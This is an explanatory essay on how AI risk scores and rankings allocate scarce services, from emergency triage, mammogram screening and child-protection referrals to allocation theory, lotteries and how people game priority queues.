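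The median time from arrival to a care area also fell from 12 minutes to 8, and the median stay from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study, reports that the gains were largest for the sickest patients, who left for critical care more than two hours sooner.

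Adjustment can account only for the differences researchers measured. The rollout began in May 2021, so the "before" period at the first site probably included the Covid winter of 2020–21, while the "after" period ran through the summer. Demand, staffing and free beds can all change between two such periods. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits after adoption without extra staff or space. Levin and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool made room for more patients, but more people may have come as the pandemic eased. Comparison with a department that kept its old method over the same months would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

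The tool can also look more accurate partly because people acted on it. A level 2 rating could make a doctor more inclined to send a patient to intensive care, and a patient sent there counts as critically ill. The study also didn't follow patients after they left the department. Chest pain became more common in the low-priority levels once nurses had the tool. That may be right, since most chest pain isn't a heart attack, but the results would not include anyone who had one the day after going home from the fast track.

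### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Nurses who agreed most often with the software's recommendations generally identified critically ill patients better than the software did alone, while those who agreed least always did worse than the software. A manager might conclude that nurses should agree more often.

Taylor and colleagues warn that the nurses with high agreement may have had better clinical judgement to begin with. Skill alone would produce this pattern even if nobody looked at the screen, because a skilled nurse and accurate software will often both be right. Suppose each patient is either urgent or not, the software is right 80% of the time, and the nurses' mistakes are unrelated to the software's. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with the software in 74% of cases, while a nurse who is right 60% of the time will agree in 56%.

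The high-agreement nurses also beat the software, so some of their overrides must have been useful. Pushing everyone towards full agreement would remove that advantage. To test whether the tool improves a nurse's decisions, a hospital would have to show its recommendations for a random half of patients and compare each nurse's decisions with and without them.

### A comparison of three triage systems in Istanbul

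A study at a public hospital in Istanbul found much larger differences. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared Infermedica, a commercial AI triage product, with the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester scale, in 6,000 patients each over 23 days. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes to see a doctor with the AI, 25 with the Emergency Severity Index and 35 with the Manchester scale. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI than with the Manchester scale. Boğa reports no ties to the makers of any of the systems.

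Several details make these figures hard to trust, though they would be the best evidence that AI triage saves lives if a reliable trial had produced them.

The paper describes its patients as randomised but calls the study observational and warns against drawing causal conclusions. Randomly allocating 6,000 patients to each system should have produced three groups that were about equally ill. But the study classed 9.9% of the AI group, 10.2% of the index group and 20.0% of the Manchester group as "poor" risk, using the same criteria for everyone, including vital signs on arrival. A gap that wide doesn't arise by chance, so either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which could explain their deaths, or the classification depended on the triage system. The study had also excluded patients with unstable vital signs, so it isn't clear who the 1,198 "poor" risk patients in the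 Manchester group were.

The error rates have a similar problem. Two doctors checked 300 charts per system for triage mistakes, and the paper gives error rates of 0.93%, 2.17% and 2.70%, none of which matches a whole number of charts out of 300. The results table lists errors out of 6,000 patients per group, although nobody had reviewed most of their charts.

Patients' satisfaction scores ranged from 8 to 10 in the AI group, 7 to 9 in the index group and 6 to 8 in the Manchester group. These ranges are narrow for thousands of people who had just been to a crowded emergency department. The paper reports a 71% response rate, yet its table counts every patient.

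The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit. It waived consent because the study used routine data and made no intervention beyond standard care, but the hospital normally uses a three-colour system and its nurses had trained for three days on the systems under test. These problems don't prove that the AI did worse than the paper reports, but they do mean that the 18,000 patients add very little to what we know about waits or deaths. A review that pooled this study with sounder ones, weighted by size, would give it far too much influence.

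### Mammograms with one reader or two

Sweden's MASAI trial is much stronger evidence, and it used AI to ration a different kind of attention, the second reading of a mammogram. In standard breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and those with high scores went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University, which led the research.

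The trial randomised 105,934 women. Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group, which implies that about 88% of that group's mammograms went to a single reader. Even so, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Finding more cancers doesn't show that fewer women suffer from them. The final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore reports interval cancers, which are found between a clear mammogram and the next screening round. Many of these are cancers that the readers missed or that grow quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This met the study's goal of showing that AI was not appreciably worse, but the 12%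 reduction could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, though the paper presents those counts as descriptive.

In MASAI, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm, and treating them harms women without benefit. The trial can't yet show how many cancers are in each group, but if most are early diagnoses, the AI group should have fewer cancers to find at the next round. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

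MASAI tested risk scoring and image marking together, so we can't know how much of the improvement came from deciding whose scans got two readers. The reduction in workload did come mainly from that decision, and it is the main difference from LungIMPACT. MASAI removed nearly half of the readings, which gave radiologists time for other work, while reordering the X-ray worklist in LungIMPACT left staff with the same number of X-rays to report.

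### Showing a risk score to child-protection staff

Randomised evidence from outside medicine is scarce, but two American experiments have tested risk scores for child protection. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) randomised whether staff saw a score when deciding which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. This is more a decision about whether to investigate a report than when, but both kinds of decision allocate investigators' scarce time.

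Grimon and Mills found that, across 4,681 cases, children's hospital admissions for injury were 29% lower when staff had the score, and that harm fell more for disadvantaged groups. The agency also investigated Black children less. Hospital admissions are much more convincing evidence than the agency's own records, which depend directly on whom it chose to investigate. Injury admissions are uncommon, however, so the 29% drop may reflect a modest number of children.

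An earlier version of the study found that, without the score, workers already investigated families with high predicted risk more often than others. With the score, they became less likely to investigate those families and more likely to investigate families with low predicted risk, so they were not simply following it. Grimon and Mills attribute the better results to a shift in the staff's attention, with workers looking harder at other information the tool highlighted and aiming investigations at children in greater danger. A score that already summarises a family's history may let staff concentrate on what the caller has just reported.

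The experiment therefore shows what happened when staff saw a score and made their own decisions. These results don't show what would happen if an agency sent investigators strictly in order of the score. The researchers also thank Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of Allegheny County's tool, for "indispensable support and feedback", so the study was not fully independent of the people who build such scores.

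Staff in Northampton County responded more as a designer would expect. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised whether supervisors saw a score for 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements, while little changed for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The outcome measure is weaker than Colorado's, because a child in a foster home no longer lives with the family in the earlier reports. The fall in new reports may partly reflect the move itself, and it doesn't show whether the child is better off.

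### Why most studies measure only accuracy

Trials that measure outcomes are uncommon because researchers have to change how a service treats people and then follow them, whereas they can measure accuracy with only past records and a computer. Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage in emergency and acute care, published between 2010 and 2025. The review's pooled result, from four studies of adults in emergency departments, covers only accuracy.

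The measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill than to one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The pooled AUC was 0.874, and in four studies that compared them directly, AI-assisted models scored between 0.065 and 0.120 higher than the alternative. That is a real advantage in sorting past patients, but the AUC doesn't depend on where a hospital draws the line between urgent and standard, so it can't show how many patients would be put in the wrong group.

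The review projects that, per 10,000 emergency visits, AI-assisted triage with such accuracy might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more people. That works out to about one to ten more false alarms for each extra patient caught. These are model calculations, as are the review's economic and equity figures. The reported cuts of 15% to 40% in the time to a clinical assessment came from tele-triage, in which patients have their first assessment remotely, so they are weak evidence of what a ranking model would do.

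A study at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York compared a model's forecasts of who would need a hospital bed with the judgements of more than 500 nurses, over nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The model forecast admissions accurately, and adding the nurses' predictions didn't significantly improve its forecasts. In Taylor's study, by contrast, the nurses who agreed most with the software did better than the software alone. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both findings may hold. Neither comparison shows whether an earlier forecast gets anyone a bed sooner, which depends on whether a ward has one free.

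People using a model can also be less accurate than the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult written cases, while doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%. The trial tested open-ended diagnosis with an old model, so the scores don't transfer to a triage queue. But it shows why a service can't assume that its staff will be as accurate with a model as the model is alone.

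A model may also perform worse in daily use than buyers expect. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily notice either error rate.

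Software can even lower the quality of attention a case gets when its turn comes. In an experiment described in the same review, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The researchers chose many difficult cases, so the fall is probably smaller in routine work. If the same thing happens with a ranked list, a patient the software ranks too low waits longer and then has their scan read less suspiciously. LungIMPACT couldn't detect this effect because reporters saw the software's markings on every day of the trial. MASAI's count of interval cancers would have revealed a serious loss of vigilance, since cancers that every reader misses often later cause symptoms.

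## Is a better ranking worth more than more staff?

A service with money to spare can buy a more accurate model or pay for more staff time to work through the queue. In LungIMPACT, the software already flagged most of the cancers, but patients waited a long time for a CT scan, so a more accurate product would probably have done little for them. The choice is harder when both options would help.

In the earlier example, a clinician is busy 90% of the time and sees flagged cases first, and the model catches 82% of the urgent cases. The hospital could replace the model with one that catches 92% without flagging more cases, or keep the model and have a colleague take over a tenth of all cases.

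| | Average wait, urgent cases | Average wait, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 29 min | 90 min |
| Better model | 19 min | 90 min |
| Colleague takes a tenth of the cases | 17 min | 43 min |

Here the extra help does slightly more for urgent patients than the better model does, and it halves the average wait, which reordering can't do. The result depends on how busy she is. If she were busy only 60% of the time, patients seen in order of arrival would wait 15 minutes on average, and neither change would save them much time. The table also leaves out prices. A hospital pays part of a salary every year, but it can spread the cost of a model over thousands of patients.

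### What a better model is worth in extra places

Some services never get to everyone, so what matters is how much good they do with the places they have. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derives a formula for this. He assumes that the benefit of help varies between people along a bell curve, and that the service helps those with the highest predicted benefit. The average benefit per member of the population is then

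α × μ + γ × σ × h(α)

Here α is the share of the population that the service can help, μ is the average benefit of being helped, σ is the standard deviation of that benefit, and γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. The last factor, h(α), is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off the top α. Choosing people at random would achieve α × μ, and prediction adds the rest.

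Suppose 10,000 pupils could use a counsellor, and the counsellors have time for 200. Counselling is worth 1 point to the average pupil, with a standard deviation of 2. The current model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the actual benefit, so they explain 16% of the variation.

| Who gets the places | Total benefit |
| --- | --- |
| 200 pupils chosen at random | 200 |
| 200 chosen with the current model | 587 |
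| 200 chosen with a better model (correlation 0.5) | 684 |
| 300 chosen with the current model | 844 |
| 200 chosen with a perfect model | 1,168 |

Having a model nearly triples the benefit. Improving it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 97 points. The school could get the same gain by keeping the old model and adding 37 places. Even a perfect model is worth no more than raising places from 200 to about 430. When places are this scarce, the pupil who just misses out would gain almost as much (2.6 points) as the average pupil who gets in (2.9).

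Perdomo proves that for small α, raising the share of people helped by one percentage point does roughly γ ÷ α times as much good as raising the correlation by 0.01. In this example γ ÷ α is 20, and the exact ratio of benefits is nearer 27. This comparison overstates the case for staff, because one percentage point of the population is 100 more pupils, or 50% more places. If we increase each by 10% instead, the extra places add about 9% to the total benefit and the higher correlation adds about 7%. Adding staff still does more good, but a difference in price could easily reverse the advantage. Perdomo leaves prices to the operator.

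He also limits his results to help that benefits most people, such as tutoring or vaccination. They don't cover invasive medical tests, where a good model is also valuable because it spares people a harmful procedure. His model predicts benefit directly, which few services have the data to do.

Services more often try to find the people who are worst off. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) tested this with the records of 274,515 German jobseekers and a model that predicts how long each person will stay out of work. The model explained 15% of the variation, which is typical of such predictions. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Job centres would find 28% of these long spells by interviewing the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, and 56% by interviewing the top 25%. To find three-quarters,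 they would have to interview about 40%. A decision tree that fits on a single sheet of paper did only 1–8% worse than the full model.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that gains in accuracy are worth most when a service has no working model yet, or when its model is almost perfect and it has just enough capacity for everyone in need. In between, where most services are, a small increase in capacity usually helps a service find more people in need than an equally small gain in accuracy. They assume that interviewing someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, which is reasonable for a job centre but not for a child-protection investigation. Accuracy may also be hard to improve, however much a service spends. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites research suggesting that much of how people's lives turn out is difficult to predict by any method.

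### When a service can do without individual scores

A service could skip individual scores and send help to the school, clinic or neighbourhood with the worst average. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches in a mathematical model, where individual prediction does better only when the places are fairly similar and the budget is large.

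For example, suppose a council can pay for 100 places, but scoring every family would use up the money for 20 of them. If 80% of the families it then picks need help, the remaining 80 places reach 64 families in need. If 70% of families in the poorest neighbourhood need help, offering all 100 places there at random reaches 70. If only 40% of families there needed help, the random offer would reach 40, and scoring would be worth its cost. With money for 1,000 places, the cost of scoring would hardly matter, and the poorest neighbourhood might not have enough families to fill them.

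The result depends on how well a council's costs and neighbourhoods match the model's assumptions. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) says these assumptions fit some settings, such as sending resources to schools, better than others. Inequality can also affect when a service should act. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) analyses services that could act now on a crude prediction or collect more data first. When a few people are much worse off than the rest, waiting for the better prediction may not be justified.

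Wisconsin's dropout-prediction system fits this theory. The state launched it in 2012, partly to reduce racial gaps in achievement. It uses about 40 facts about each pupil, and the state has records for more than 300,000 pupils. The scores were accurate, but a 2023 study by Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe did not show that they raised graduation rates. The study was observational, so it can't rule out a small benefit.

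Liu and colleagues report that, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Because the programme combined data with advising, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right students.

### Strict ranking and weighted shares

If a service can't add staff, it still has to decide how to divide the places it has. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two common rules. Under strict ranking, the service fills the top category first, then the next, until its places run out. With B places, the chance that a person in a given category gets one is

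- 1, if B covers that category and all those above it
- (B − the number of people in higher categories) ÷ the number in this category, if the places run out partway through it
- 0, if they have run out already

Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed proportion of the places. A person's chance is the smaller of 1 and

(w × B) ÷ (W × n)

where w is the category's weight, W is the sum of all the weights, and n is the number of people in the category.

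Suppose 200 people are urgent and 800 are standard. Groups X and Y have 500 members each, with 180 urgent cases in X and 20 in Y. Under weighted shares, urgent cases get 70% of the places.

| Places | Strict: X | Strict: Y | Ratio | Weighted: X | Weighted: Y | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 68% | 52% | 1.3 | 50% | 26% | 2.0 |
| 300 | 44% | 16% | 2.8 | 43% | 15% | 2.9 |
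| 200 | 36% | 4% | 9 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 100 | 18% | 2% | 9 | 15% | 5% | 3 |

With strict ranking, the gap between the groups is 16 percentage points at both 600 places and 100. But as places fall from 600 to 100, members of Y go from being slightly less likely than members of X to get a place to being one-ninth as likely. An official who looks only at the gap would miss this change. Moon and Guha think the ratio of the two groups' chances is closer to how applicants experience the system.

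They also show that this ratio can become arbitrarily large as places become scarce, though not in every queue. In the table, it stops at 9 once only urgent cases get places, because X has nine times as many urgent members as Y. If Y had one urgent member and X had 199, it would reach 199. So the ratio grows without limit only when a group has almost nobody in the top category. This is more likely when categories are narrow, and a system that ranks every individual in effect puts each person in their own category.

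Weighted shares keep the ratio down, but they have drawbacks. With 100 places, strict ranking gives all of them to urgent people, while weighted shares give 30 to less urgent people. With 600 places, this simple weighted rule reserves 420 for 200 urgent people and leaves 220 unused, though any real service would presumably reassign them.

Moon and Guha illustrate the two rules with shelter data from a large North American city, collected in October 2024. They suppose that the city gives families priority over single adults for permanent housing, and compare refugee claimants, who are more often in families, with everyone else. If 5% of the shelter population gets housing, strict ranking houses 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of the others, making the claimants 26% more likely to get a place. With weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, the gap falls to 13%. The city's population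 figures are real, but the researchers chose the weights arbitrarily and modelled a single round of allocation. The ratio between the two groups' chances under strict ranking peaks when only families get housing, so having fewer places would not raise it.

### Does a more accurate score make groups less equal?

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, extend this argument to systems that score individuals. They assume that risk follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread but a higher average in one. When few people get help, the ratio between the groups' chances grows roughly in proportion to

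exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Here t is the score that a person needs to get help, ρ is the correlation between score and true risk, and Δ is the gap between the groups' average risks. When places are scarcer, t is higher, so a given improvement in accuracy widens the ratio more.

In one simulation, the average risk of two groups differs by half a standard deviation, and 5% of people get help. With perfect scores, 7.4% of the higher-risk group and 2.6% of the lower-risk group are chosen. If the correlation between scores and true risk were only 0.5, those shares would be 6.3% and 3.7%. Errors in the scores make selection partly random, which gives the lower-risk group more places.

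The researchers found the same pattern in real records, using a risk score for 135,482 American breast cancer patients and a language model's reading of case notes on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency. At 5% capacity, the breast cancer score would choose 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. In both tests, the researchers added random noise to existing scores to see what would happen if they were worse. They did not study a service that switched to a better model.

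Whether these gaps are unfair is also debatable. In the breast cancer data, Black patients were about twice as likely as white patients to die of the disease within five years, so a ranking by need should choose them more often. In the simulation, the people chosen with perfect scores have a risk about 2.1 standard deviations above the population average, compared with about 1.1 for those chosen with a correlation of 0.5. The less accurate scores make selection more equal between groups by passing over high-risk people in both.

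The argument is much stronger when the gap in scores doesn't reflect need. For example, a model that predicts spending ranks Black patients below equally sick white patients, and improving its predictions could exclude more of them. Moon and colleagues recommend that agencies calculate how the ratio would change under budget cuts and with scores of different accuracy. That would show an agency how much its cut-off matters, but it would still need to find out whether the gap comes from need or from using a proxy for need.

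### Flagging as many people as staff can see

Many services use a score to decide whom to invite, rather than to select people directly. A hospital might remind high-risk patients to book a screening, but some will ignore the reminder and other patients will book without one. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, work out how many people a service should flag in this situation.

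In their example, 100 people have risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model ranks them perfectly. A flagged person asks for an appointment with probability 0.6 and anyone else with probability 0.1. If more people ask than staff can see, staff choose among them at random, as a first-come, first-served booking system roughly does. The table shows how many people who need care get an appointment.

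| People flagged | Expected requests | In need and seen, 10 slots | In need and seen, 20 slots | In need and seen, 40 slots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 25 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| 40 | 30 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

With 40 slots, the hospital should flag 60 people, because flagging fewer leaves slots empty. With 10 slots, it should flag about 30, even though enough people would request them without any flags. The invitations bring in more high-risk people to compete with those who would have come anyway. Flagging more than 30 starts to bring in lower-risk people, who take slots from those at higher risk.

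Chan and colleagues prove that, as a general rule, the service should find the number of flags that fills its slots and the number that makes the average request most valuable, and use whichever is larger. A cut-off chosen only for its accuracy, such as one that catches 80% of cases, is therefore right only by coincidence, and a service that hires or loses staff may need to move it. The loss from a poor cut-off can be small, as in the 10-slot column, or large, as with 40 slots.

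They also simulated a sepsis alert system with records from eight New York hospitals, assuming a physician assistant can check only a limited number of patients per shift. Common cut-offs lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best one achieved. In some conditions, a model with an AUC of 0.806 did up to 22.8% better than one with an AUC of 0.826, because the AUC also counts performance at cut-offs the hospital would never use. So a buyer who picks the model with the highest AUC can end up with a less useful one.

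The rule applies to services that don't rank the people who respond. If staff see everyone strictly in order of score, low-risk requests can't displace high-risk ones, so the hospital can flag everybody without harming the outcome. It would then need an accurate ranking of requests instead of a carefully chosen cut-off.

### Leaving part of the order to chance

A strict cut-off treats two people with nearly equal scores very differently. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that services should use lotteries for some of their places. They start from Broome's view that a lottery gives people whose claims go unmet a partial substitute, and add that a model's estimate of those claims is uncertain. A fixed ranking repeats its mistakes about the same people. If several services use one model, a person it underrates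 may be turned down by all of them. In a permanent backlog, someone could come just below the cut-off every week.

Only some people would enter the proposed lottery. In one version, the service gives half its places to the people with the highest scores and fills the rest by lottery among those nearest the cut-off, with better odds for higher scores. With 100 places, the top 50 people each get one, and the next 100 enter the lottery for the other 50.

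Jain and his co-authors tested this on Swiss records of people who had received no help with unemployment, 44% of whom were still out of work a year later. They simulated having places for a quarter of them. Among the people chosen by strict ranking, about 63% stayed unemployed for at least a year. Under the partial lottery, that share was 0.8 percentage points lower. In another version, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone whom all 11 chose, and filled the remaining places by a lottery in which a person's odds depended on how many models had chosen them. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places and lowered the share by only 0.2 points.

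The strongest reply is that a lottery knowingly passes over people in greater need. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines two patients who need the same medicine. Without it, one will die and the other will only lose a finger. He argues that it would be very unfair if the second patient won the medicine in a weighted lottery. Jain and colleagues accept this, so they keep the clearest cases out of the draw.

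The reply still applies near the cut-off, on a smaller scale. A loss of 0.8 points means that for every 1,000 places, about eight more go to people who would have found work within the year anyway, and eight people who needed help go without. Jain and his co-authors measured these losses against what happened to real people, so on average the higher scores did identify greater need. They suggest that such losses may be illusory because nobody knows people's true claims, but that argument is fairer when models disagree about who should be chosen.

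How much this matters depends on what people lose by missing out. A difference of eight jobseekers in 1,000 may be acceptable if it gives people near the cut-off a chance, particularly if those who lose can enter the next draw. In an emergency department, a patient who loses a draw may not live to enter another, so even a small difference in estimated risk is a good reason to see the sicker patient first.

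## How do people learn to move up the queue?

In the comparisons so far, the facts about each person stay the same whatever rule the service adopts. But once a score decides who gets help sooner, people have a reason to change what goes into it. The person changing it may be the applicant, a relative, a doctor, a local official or a stranger.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means changing the information a system receives in order to rise in the queue, without a matching change in need. Suppose a man who wants home care tells the service that he hasn't fallen this year, and later changes his answer to three falls. The service would receive the same answer in three different cases. He may have fallen three times since, so his need has risen. He may have hidden the falls out of pride until his daughter persuaded him to mention them, which is honest self-advocacy. Or the falls may never have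 happened, and he is gaming.

A useful test is whether an operator who knew all the facts would want the case to move up. A helper who draws out true facts passes this test, but one who invents them fails. A doctor who sends a patient to intensive care only to raise the patient's place on a list also fails, even though the stay is real, because the patient is no sicker than before.

Some ways of moving up a queue fall between gaming and real improvement. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Someone who saves to impress a lender still has the savings, so the better score is at least partly deserved. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) discusses activists who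 spend time rewording posts to get them past automated moderation. The paper treats this as a valuable form of control over a decision, although the posts mean the same as before. Likewise, a patient whose illness a form handles badly might game it by exaggerating one answer, which would improve the order if it moved her to the place her real condition deserves.

### Who changes the record

Applicants can misreport their circumstances. Björkegren and colleagues describe an experiment in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look poorer.

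Relatives, caseworkers and paid advisers may know from earlier cases which answers move a person up the queue. The trade in such advice could grow large, as it seems to have in credit scoring, where Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Much of this advice may be honest, but an adviser who is paid only when the client succeeds has less reason to stick to the truth.

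Staff can raise their own clients' scores, out of sympathy or for their own advantage. They see many cases, so they quickly learn what affects a score. One staff member can alter thousands of records.

On platforms, people can move someone else's post up the review queue against the poster's wishes. In mass reporting, a group files many reports against a post it dislikes, hoping to get it reviewed sooner or removed automatically. The reports also take reviewers' time away from other posts. A count of 500 reports doesn't show whether 500 people objected separately or answered one person's call.

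Chatbots make several of these routes easier. A patient with poor English can advocate for herself by using one to turn a muddled account into a clear one. But the chatbot may add a plausible symptom that she doesn't have, and she may send the request without noticing. In the experiments on emergency department notes, how a detail was phrased affected which of two patients a language model put first.

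### When gaming pays

A person has reason to game when the gain from a higher place exceeds the cost of changing what the system sees. Computer scientists study this under the name strategic classification, and Moritz Hardt and colleagues published an early paper on it in 2016. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) restates the usual model. The operator first chooses a rule f, which gives each person +1 for yes or −1 for no. Someone whose true details are x then decides which details x′ to present, and picks those that maximise

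f(x′) − λ × c(x, x′)

Here c is the cost of making x look like x′, and λ sets how heavily that cost counts. A yes is worth 2 more than a no, so a person who would otherwise get a no will game the system if λ × c is below 2. People who already qualify have no reason to change, and the cost is too high for people far below the cut-off. The model therefore predicts that many people will only just qualify.

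The operator can anticipate how people will respond to a rule and choose the one that will be most accurate after they have. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that Hardt and colleagues showed that finding a nearly ideal rule is computationally intractable in general, but practical under some assumptions about how hard it is for people to game the rule. Real people also calculate less carefully than the model assumes, and often learn from others. *Beyond Rational Illusion* seeks a more realistic account of their behaviour, and *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) studies people who imitate their peers.

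In a ranking, unlike a simple cut-off, one person can move up only if others move down. Suppose a list has 1,000 people with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, so there are ten people for every point, and the service sees ten people a day. A person who exaggerates their answers gains 5 points, which moves them past 50 others and saves five days. If exaggerating is less trouble than waiting five more days, nearly everyone will do it. Once everyone does, all the scores are 5 points higher, the order is the same and nobody gets help sooner. But nobody can safely stop, because anyone who goes back to honest answers drops about 50 places.

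Now suppose only 300 people can afford an adviser, and they are spread evenly through the list. Each of them passes 35 honest people and gets help three and a half days sooner. Each honest person drops behind 15 others and waits a day and a half longer. The average wait hasn't changed, but two people with the same need are now five days apart because one could pay for an adviser.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models manipulation as harder for some groups than others, and compares this to unequal access to test preparation, which tends to follow income and race. Confidence, free time and fluent English, as well as money, make it easier to present a case well.

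Gaming can improve a ranking if the people in greatest need find it easiest to game. Some welfare programmes deliberately make applying tedious, on the theory that only people who need the benefit will put up with it. The theory is less convincing for home care or mental health services, where the people in greatest need may be the least able to finish a long form.

### Colombia's poverty score

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines a national survey that Colombia used between 1994 and 2003 to find its poorest families. Interviewers went door to door, and a hand-written formula turned the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The score determined who was eligible rather than who went first, so the incentive to manipulate it was strongest near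 the cutoff.

Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover studied about 18 million individual records and found that, from 1998, the number of families dropped sharply just above a score of 47. The drop grew larger over the following years. They found no drop at 47 when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody's benefits depended on the answers. The formula itself could not have produced the drop, because the number of possible combinations of answers changes smoothly around that score.

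Some of the records are hard to explain innocently. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same place and month, and 97% of them fell below the cut-off, compared with about half of respondents in the 1993 household survey.

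In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so cheating usually meant falsifying the answers rather than the total. Camacho and Conover point mainly to local officials, who could win votes by extending benefits. Applicants could have lied to interviewers, and there were stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children. But 45,000 applicants could hardly have given the same answers without help, and a supervisor would have noticed the repetition. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, but only in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers.

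Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Not all of this was necessarily a loss, since people at the cut-off lived on about $49 a month in 1993, adjusted for prices, and many of those just above it were poor too. Camacho and Conover accept that the cheating may have done some good if the people whose scores fell were truly in need. It would have done harm if they were mainly people with political connections.

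### Livers and intensive care beds

*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) examines the waiting list for liver transplants in the United States. Transplant centres performed about 6,000 liver transplants a year, and more than 2,000 people died each year while waiting. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care went ahead of everyone else on the local list, whatever their condition. Centres decided whom to admit to intensive care, so they could move a patient up the list. The Chicago Tribune reported that some patients listed as in intensive care at one Chicago hospital had spent weekends at home, and that one was in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the public insurer, eventually fined the hospital $2 million.

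Until 1 March 2002, being in intensive care moved US patients up the waiting list for a liver transplant. If doctors had been admitting only patients who needed intensive care, admissions should have stayed about the same after that rule ended. Instead they fell by roughly half, according to *Rationing through Classification*, a paper by the economists Edwin Muñoz-Rodriguez and James Schummer that cites Snyder's study.

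Snyder compared areas with one transplant centre and areas with several. Moving a patient up the list can win a centre a liver that would have gone to a local rival, but a centre without rivals gains little because it only moves its own patients past one another. Intensive care use and the share of relatively healthy patients among those admitted both fell most in areas with several centres. The pattern was consistent, though not every version of the analysis gave a statistically significant result.

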